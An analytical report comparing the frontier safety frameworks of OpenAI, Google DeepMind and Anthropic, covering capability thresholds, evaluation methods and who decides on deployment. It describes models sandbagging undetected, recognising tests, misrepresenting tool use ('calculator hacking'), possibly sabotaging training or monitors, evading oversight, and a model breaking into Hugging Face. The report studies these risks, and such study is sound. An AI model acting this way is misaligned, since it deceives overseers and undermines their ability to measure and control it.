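A success shows that an agent can do something, but a failure may only reflect a poor scaffold, a small budget or bad luck. This makes it risky to wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. The "cannot rule out" rule, which treats a model as over the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise, lets a company act sooner. OpenAI applied it to Astra based on a few days of preliminary results and expert assessments.

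The rule makes sense because missing a capability could lead to irreversible harm, which is much worse than spending money and time on unnecessary safeguards. The precaution can still be disruptive, as when OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's further tests later supported the precaution, but one case can't show how often the rule causes a false alarm.

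False alarms become more likely when models saturate a test, scoring so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its cyber suites, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks would take a person up to 12 hours, so the suite could not show how the models would do on longer ones. A company that relies on a saturated test cannot rule out the capability in any later model that also does well. It may then restrict models that are not dangerous, which would hinder legitimate users such as security researchers, and the threshold will no longer help it decide which models need the most protection.

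The best remedy is to build harder tests before models saturate the old ones, and to state in advance what result would rule out the capability. For example, the company could require no successes in 59 independent attempts at each of several hard targets, using its best scaffold and a budget large enough that raising it further doesn't improve the success rate. For each target, that would rule out a success rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. Lower rates would still matter if the company planned to run hundreds of copies of the model.

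### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

We have assumed so far that the model tries its best in tests. OpenAI's framework defines sandbagging as a model's ability and tendency to perform differently enough in tests than in real use to make the test results invalid. OpenAI says it would respond by either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or using a conservative upper estimate of how the model would perform without sandbagging.

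The framework doesn't explain how to calculate that upper estimate. A cautious evaluator could credit the agent with a complete attack if it can carry out each step separately. A harder problem is that someone first has to suspect sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to do so. This makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted.

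A model can also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether transcripts came from evaluations or ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognizable from their format, for example because they used exam-style questions or requested a file called solution.py.

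A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem for capability tests, since the score is still valid if the model tries hard anyway. It is a serious problem for tests of what a model tends to do, since the model may behave well only because it notices that someone is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

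### Replaying past use

Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by building it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's final reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count various kinds of misbehavior, giving OpenAI a forecast it can check against real conversations after release.

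OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real conversations.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on types of prohibited content whose rates changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than an assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search.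 The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the live one.

Such differences matter even more for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. It gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI used about 120,000 coding runs by its employees with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

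To check how realistic these simulations were, OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5 percent when it had all of it, which is close to guessing. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, misbehavior rates were also close to the real ones. That supports the simulation's realism, but it doesn't test a forecast of how a new model will behave.

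Deployment Simulation measures what a model tends to do in ordinary use, so it cannot establish whether a determined attacker could push the system over a capability threshold. OpenAI also doesn't expect it to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For the coding agent, the old records also contain no browser logins, day-long runs or cooperating copies. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method is robust to sudden changes in what a model can do or reach. The method is therefore better suited to checking new weights in an existing product than to checking new permissions, for which the company has to build new test environments.

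## What a crossed threshold requires at OpenAI

Suppose tests show that the coding agent can break into reasonably well-defended networks by itself, or cannot rule this out. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company must do after such a result. Its duties depend on the category of capability and on whether the system has reached the High or Critical threshold.

### The thresholds and their duties

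The table paraphrases OpenAI's definitions. "High standard" is the company's own term for the level of protection that goes with a High capability.

| Category and level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls at the High standard; safeguards against misuse at the High standard before external deployment |
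| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to tools and equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard; contributions to public policy and pandemic preparedness |
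| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls at the High standard; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to cyberdefense |
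| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention; or devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at the High standard |
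| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same halt |

The High security standard includes strict limits on who can access the model, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock incident response and regular outside audits. OpenAI requires these controls earlier than the other safeguards, while it is still developing a High model.

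Version 2 contains no Critical standard. Under a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI specifies one, but a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. OpenAI would therefore have to implement the new safeguards as well as specify them.

### Tools and autonomy in the definitions

Two of the Critical definitions mention tools. The cybersecurity definition refers to a "tool-augmented model", and the biology definition covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment". The biology wording means OpenAI has to judge what the model could do in an automated laboratory, even if nobody has connected it to one.

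Both definitions also include the phrase "without human intervention". In biology, this phrase marks much of the difference between High and Critical, since at High a person still does the work with the model's help. In cybersecurity, High already covers end-to-end automated attacks, and a model reaches Critical by attacking harder targets or inventing new methods. The coding agent could therefore reach High in cybersecurity partly because its scaffold lets it complete attacks that the same weights could only describe in a chat window.

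Long-range Autonomy is only a Research Category, so it creates no obligations by itself. As a "potential response", OpenAI lists requiring a "misalignment" safeguards report, which covers the risk that the model itself causes harm, if a model has this ability and is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category. OpenAI defers specific deployment milestones until the category matures.

OpenAI's definition of Long-range Autonomy is nearly circular. OpenAI counts only sequences of actions sufficient to realize a High threat model, such as a cyberattack, and a model that can complete one without direction probably already has High cyber capability. An agent that does a company's bookkeeping for a month without supervision may have no Long-range Autonomy under this definition.

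Another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, covers a model's ability and tendency to deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it. If OpenAI finds either in a model that is High or Critical in another category, its argument for the safeguards must still hold if the model behaves that way. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework grades autonomy as part of loss of control but attaches no specific safeguard to any grade.

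### Uneven duties at the High level

Cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High directly requires safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized limiting this requirement to cybersecurity, but welcomed the new attention to misalignment inside the company.

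That is a good reason to include cybersecurity, but it doesn't explain leaving out self-improvement. A model that gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a research engineer would presumably write training code, and perhaps the monitors' code too. It could sabotage that work without breaking into anything. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as a milestone by which it should have invested heavily in safety research, operations and security, ahead of the Critical level. The rule on Long-range Autonomy closes part of the gap because it covers every Tracked Category, but it applies only if OpenAI decides that the model has that autonomy.

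OpenAI's requirements also have smaller gaps. If only employees use a model rated High in biology, it needs security controls but no safeguards against misuse. OpenAI does not define "large-scale" internal deployment, so it is unclear how many engineers would have to use the coding agent before the misalignment duty applied. For customers' systems, the cybersecurity row requires only safeguards against misuse, though OpenAI separately commits to considering both malicious users and misaligned models when it selects safeguards.

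The requirement for misalignment safeguards caused a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It also called its own wording "ambiguous".

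The disputed phrase appears in the framework's column explaining the risk, and the column listing the duties has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't act alone for long has little chance to do damage, but the framework already provides for that case. "Lack of autonomous capability" is one of the five arguments OpenAI may use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, and tests of long-range autonomy are the suggested evidence. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have used the model, but it would have had to make that argument to its Safety Advisory Group. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported renewed doubts about whether OpenAI had complied with the same duty.

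### From a test result to a decision

Once the Safety Advisory Group has the Capabilities Report, it can conclude that the system has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a slower investigation by experts. OpenAI starts work on safeguards before this point if a system looks likely to cross a threshold.

Staff then list the plausible ways the deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the level it must reach. For example, a customer might tell the coding agent to attack someone else's network. The safeguard might be a classifier that blocks such requests, and the measure might be the share of expert attackers' attempts that it stops. The agent might also use a customer's password for something outside its task, which would require a different safeguard and test.

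The Safeguards Report matches each danger to its safeguards, gives the evidence that they work, estimates the remaining risk and notes any limits of the information. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier deployments.

The advisory group reads both reports and considers the threat model and the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. It may recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

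The chief executive or a delegate has the final say and can accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms and is responsible for funding the work. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without it. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports.

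Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for deploying, although it may redact or summarize them.

The quality of both reports depends on the staff who prepare them, and accounts differ on how OpenAI now organizes that work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the team remains.

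### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI may deploy a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company does not define this phrase numerically. An appendix comes closest to a definition, as it calls for OpenAI to establish that one or more accepted arguments "sufficiently" address every plausible known path to the harm.

OpenAI can make three such arguments about misuse. It can show that users can't get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access won't use it dangerously. The appendix suggests evidence for each, such as the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). OpenAI describes these lists as illustrative, so "High standard" sets no fixed requirements for safeguards against misuse or misalignment.

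The 2023 framework used a simpler test, in which OpenAI reran the capability evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place and checked whether the risk score had fallen far enough. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. One likely problem is that a model trained to refuse will score low even if a single jailbreak restores the capability. Testing each safeguard separately gives better evidence, but OpenAI no longer sets an overall pass mark.

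*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's safeguards sections generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is mostly fair. OpenAI does set a required level of performance for each safeguard, but it does so case by case, and version 2 gives no figures. If a classifier blocks 99 percent of requests for help with an attack, for example, 100 out of 10,000 get through. Whether this is sufficient depends on how many of those 100 lead to a working attack and how much damage one attack can do, and the framework sets no limit for either.

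OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the question harder because it also covers smaller harms. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Safeguards that are sufficient under the Preparedness Framework may therefore leave too much risk of these smaller incidents.

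### When a rival releases a dangerous system

OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI sets four conditions:

- it must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- it must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
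- it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The full framework adds that OpenAI must share information to validate its claim to be more protective.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve less when an attacker can use another. If criminals can download an equally capable hacking model, strict refusals from OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience legitimate users. The usual worry is that each company will use the others' lapses to justify its own. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does little to prevent this if the rival has almost no safeguards, because slightly stronger ones would satisfy it. The condition on overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

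The argument also works only for misuse. A rival's careless release does not make it safer for OpenAI to run a misaligned agent inside its own network, because the danger there comes from what that agent can reach. Yet the clause covers all the safeguards in a capability area, including those against misalignment. Rival systems can also influence a decision without the clause, because the advisory group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the four conditions do not apply to that judgment.

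### Does the framework guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that version 2 commits the company to very little. The paper uses affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. The paper examines what passages of the framework request, demand, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse, separately for OpenAI's leadership, the advisory group and the board committee.

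They found requests in the framework but no demands. For example, they read the sentence about filibustering as allowing the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations. They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories, and concluded that OpenAI prioritized evaluating only three of the categories. Finally, they argued that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, because it dropped that level from the framework and requires no extra safeguards below High.

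This result comes partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues reserve "demand" for something that nobody can work around, and they stress that the framework is only a PDF file. No written policy could pass that test, so failing it does not distinguish OpenAI's framework from a much stricter one. The point about Medium capabilities is also weaker than it sounds, because any system of thresholds permits models below the lowest one. The disagreement is over where OpenAI set the High threshold.

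The criticism of the chief executive's power is much stronger. OpenAI says it does not deploy High models until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, and the chief executive decides whether it has. The board can overrule that decision, but the framework does not require it to review any particular case. Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee. They cite a 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, which cannot show who sat on it when version 2 came out.

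The best reply is that the Preparedness Framework is no longer OpenAI's only safety framework. In May 2026, eight months after the study, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently minimize that risk. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which go beyond the Tracked Categories. Coggins and colleagues acknowledged that they had not systematically analyzed how the Preparedness Framework interacts with regulation.

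OpenAI took precautions with both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before it had proof that either had crossed a threshold. A policy can change what a company does even if its text guarantees nothing. But the central weakness remains, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers back to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance, and that appendix leaves the final decision to the chief executive.

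### The revision that OpenAI announced

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It designated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, but had not published a successor to version 2 by early December.

OpenAI had announced a revision two weeks before the designation. It wrote in August that it needed a broader approach that combined monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. One reason was that its precautions had depended on judging a model's capability correctly. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

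OpenAI has since described parts of what a new version of its Preparedness Framework might contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is working on a framework to codify these practices, which could become part of the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, arranges the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

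OpenAI's requirements for a model are currently spread across version 2 and these later statements. Version 2 does not specifically require OpenAI to monitor the training of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The August monitoring rules do require this when the training involves tools, at least for models as capable as Sol, which OpenAI rated High in that category. A proposal to require documentation before every frontier run would go further, because the duty would begin before anyone had found that the model crossed a threshold.

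## What a crossed threshold requires at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

If Google DeepMind had built the coding agent and found that it could break into reasonably well-defended networks, it would next have to estimate how much harm that ability could cause. A model crosses Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI would already rate the agent High, because its definition of that rating describes the attacks themselves. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic would have a duty only if the agent crossed another threshold, such as the one for misaligned systems.

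### Google DeepMind's levels

The table paraphrases Google DeepMind's five critical capability levels and two tracked ones. The security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND, where a higher number means the model's weights are protected against more capable attackers. "Remaining risk" is the risk left after safeguards.

| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security | What Google DeepMind must approve |
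|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | None named | Remaining risk, before outside release |
| The same weapons, critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Remaining risk and a safety case, before outside release |
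| Cyberattacks, critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Remaining risk and a safety case, before outside release |
| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Remaining risk and a safety case, before outside release |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Use details of its setting and get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None named | Remaining risk, before outside release and high-risk internal use |
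| AI research acceleration, critical | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, as shown by actual use | 3 | Remaining risk and a safety case, before outside release and high-risk internal use |
| AI research automation, critical | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | 4 | Remaining risk and a safety case, before outside release and high-risk internal use |

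In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised the security for the misuse levels from Security Level 2 to 2+. The extra measures are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and may include insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Level 3 adds controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, and Level 4 isolates the weights further. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model with severe cyber capability, but it argues that automated defenses could limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

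These security levels are recommendations. Google DeepMind can accept lower security that it judges adequate, for instance because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. That standard is easy to meet if other developers protect those models poorly.

Google DeepMind's framework has no critical level for misalignment alone. Version 3.0 had two exploratory ones, and version 3.1 turned the lower one into the tracked level for stealth, keeping its definition almost word for word. The level is more useful now because version 3.0 attached no explicit conditions to it. A model that reaches it now needs periodic assessments of its remaining risk. If Google DeepMind finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

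However, Google DeepMind dropped the higher level, which described a model stealthy enough to undermine human control even while the company monitored its outputs. Version 3.1 has no threshold for when monitoring stops working, and an agent could reach that point well before it could replace a research team.

Google DeepMind's rules leave another gap for the coding agent, because at the misuse levels they require deployment safeguards only for external release. If the agent reached the cyber level, employees could use it without those safeguards, although the weights would still need protection. Google DeepMind reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with malicious insiders, but those measures do little about an agent that misbehaves by itself. OpenAI covers that danger by requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber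 capability. Google DeepMind would require safeguards for internal use only if the agent reached the stealth level or an AI research level. A skilled hacking agent might well reach one of those levels, since evading oversight takes similar skills, but cyber tests alone wouldn't establish that it had.

### From an alert to a safety case

When a model reaches an alert threshold, which is set below the critical level, staff estimate how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, usually consisting of safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to raise the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too low, but a company that keeps raising it will lose its warning time.

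Once a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. It also prepares a safety case, which it defines as an assessable argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For the coding agent, Google DeepMind might argue that criminals cannot get working attacks from it. The evidence could include how often the model refuses, how long expert testers take to find a jailbreak, how few customers have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

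The assessment may also consider other companies' models. If a rival's public model has reached the same level with weaker protection, Google DeepMind treats its own release as less likely to add risk. It sets no conditions for this, whereas OpenAI sets four for adjusting its required safeguards because of a rival. Google DeepMind could therefore approve a release partly because another company had protected its model poorly.

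Version 3.0 extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models at the AI research levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that such models might act without direction and that companies would probably use them in AI development. Version 3.1 replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable severe threats. The new wording is better for agents because the old rule might have covered a chatbot used by a thousand employees but not a single agent with access to the training code, which could do more damage.

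A model reaches the acceleration level only after Google DeepMind has used it to speed up AI progress, so the first high-risk internal use may still come before any review. The company can act earlier if the model reaches an alert threshold, but it isn't required to have a safety case at that point.

A safety case for AI research can rely on a limit on the model's abilities. Google DeepMind has published such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind could not use this argument for a model that reaches the tracked level for stealth, and would instead need evidence about the model's behavior or the controls on it.

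At Google DeepMind, the governance function that decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable also reviews material updates to a safety case. The company doesn't name this function and mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

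### The framework applied to Gemini

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, as well as misalignment on an exploratory basis. The model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closer to a critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google kept its mitigations active. Under the framework, that result calls for a closer analysis and a response plan but not a safety case.

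Google was more cautious with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30, 2026, the company announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026) reports that cybersecurity defenders received it first. The framework allows this because it considers a deployment's scope when assessing risk and treats small private releases as potentially much safer than public ones.

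Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to Argon's safety in an October 13 post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a longer account, at more than 90 pages. Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and independent testers examined it in all three areas. For weapons, Google also considered whether the model recognized tests or deliberately underperformed. Google tested its cyber, chemical and biological safeguards against jailbreaks, which it graded by severity. Its other measures included monitoring after launch, action against abusive accounts and a trusted access program called Fairwind.

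The Argon report gives misalignment much more attention than the Gemini 3 Pro report did. Google grouped it with AI research under loss of control, assessed both critical and tracked levels, and examined whether Argon cheated on tasks or overreached. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Argon was automating some components while people remained involved. On that finding, Argon falls short of the acceleration level.

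The distinction between components and the whole process is reasonable, but it makes acceleration a late warning sign. Suppose AI instantly does the work that used to take a fraction *f* of a research project's time. If people still need the same time for the rest, the project can go at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half of the work allows at most a factor of two, 80 percent a factor of five, and 90 percent a factor of ten. A company could therefore see modest acceleration for a long time and then a sharp rise as AI took over the last human tasks. The share of work that AI does unaided would give an earlier signal, so Google's second finding deserves as much attention as its first.

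### Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and AI research

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern misaligned systems and automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

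The misalignment threshold is the closest thing to a threshold for autonomy. It covers systems that are heavily relied on, have broad access and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

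When a system crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe the system's capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports, along with the overall level of risk. It recommends that the industry go further, with each developer making a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. That argument could rest on code review, limits to what the model can do, restrictions on internal access or evidence about the model's behavior. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

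The automated research threshold is much higher. A company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI contributions. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

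Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, and the gains multiply. If computing and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress steady. It reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. But AI might then do a growing share of the research, with more chances for sabotage, without crossing the threshold. The misalignment threshold should cover much of that danger because it depends on how heavily people rely on AI and what the AI can access.

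For automated research, Anthropic's own plan has five main parts:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from people or models
- assess Claude's behavior systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings
- make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders who take part in its reward programs
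- report the results publicly, with review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the security projects. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to finish any of the five before it uses or releases a model. Many of them come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry includes security roughly at RAND's Level 4, controls that would bind even the chief executive, and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals. Google DeepMind also recommends Level 4 for automated research and stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Neither company unconditionally promises to provide that level of protection on its own for the most dangerous capability in its framework.

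### How Anthropic's duties changed

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate itself and adapt on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it had concluded that these abilities did not justify the stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it split in March 2025 into a lower level for fully automating entry-level AI research work and a higher level for dramatic acceleration.

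These versions still required safeguards before deployment. If a model passed a threshold that required the stricter protections known as ASL-3, Anthropic could deploy it only after implementing them and checking that the model did not need stronger ones.

The lower AI research level was hard to apply to Claude Opus 4.6. For a model that crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the main misalignment risks and explained how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective" than it wanted. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a good response because readers could examine the argument about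 sabotage without first settling whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

Evidence about a model's tendencies is uncertain too. Testers watch for models saying that they think they are being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* notes that such remarks might peak when a model is capable enough to recognize a test but not yet capable enough to avoid saying so. If so, a later fall in these remarks could mean either that the model notices tests less often or that it has stopped mentioning them.

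Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The current version has no direct successor to the entry-level research threshold and no general promise to pause. Anthropic will delay development or deployment to meet a safety standard in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
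- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards. In such a race, a promise to delay would disadvantage Anthropic most and the pressure to cut corners would be strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its leaders at the time would decide.

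In exchange, the rewrite gave outsiders more information. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own models add little to the industry's total. In a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He responded that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That weakens the claim that the old promise was binding, but under the old policy Anthropic would have had to abandon the promise publicly before proceeding without adequate safeguards.

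### Who decides, and how much discretion they need

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment and any resulting deployment plans are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, both bodies must approve the report. This is a better safeguard on the use of that argument than either OpenAI or Google DeepMind has.

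Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but the reviewers cannot block a deployment.

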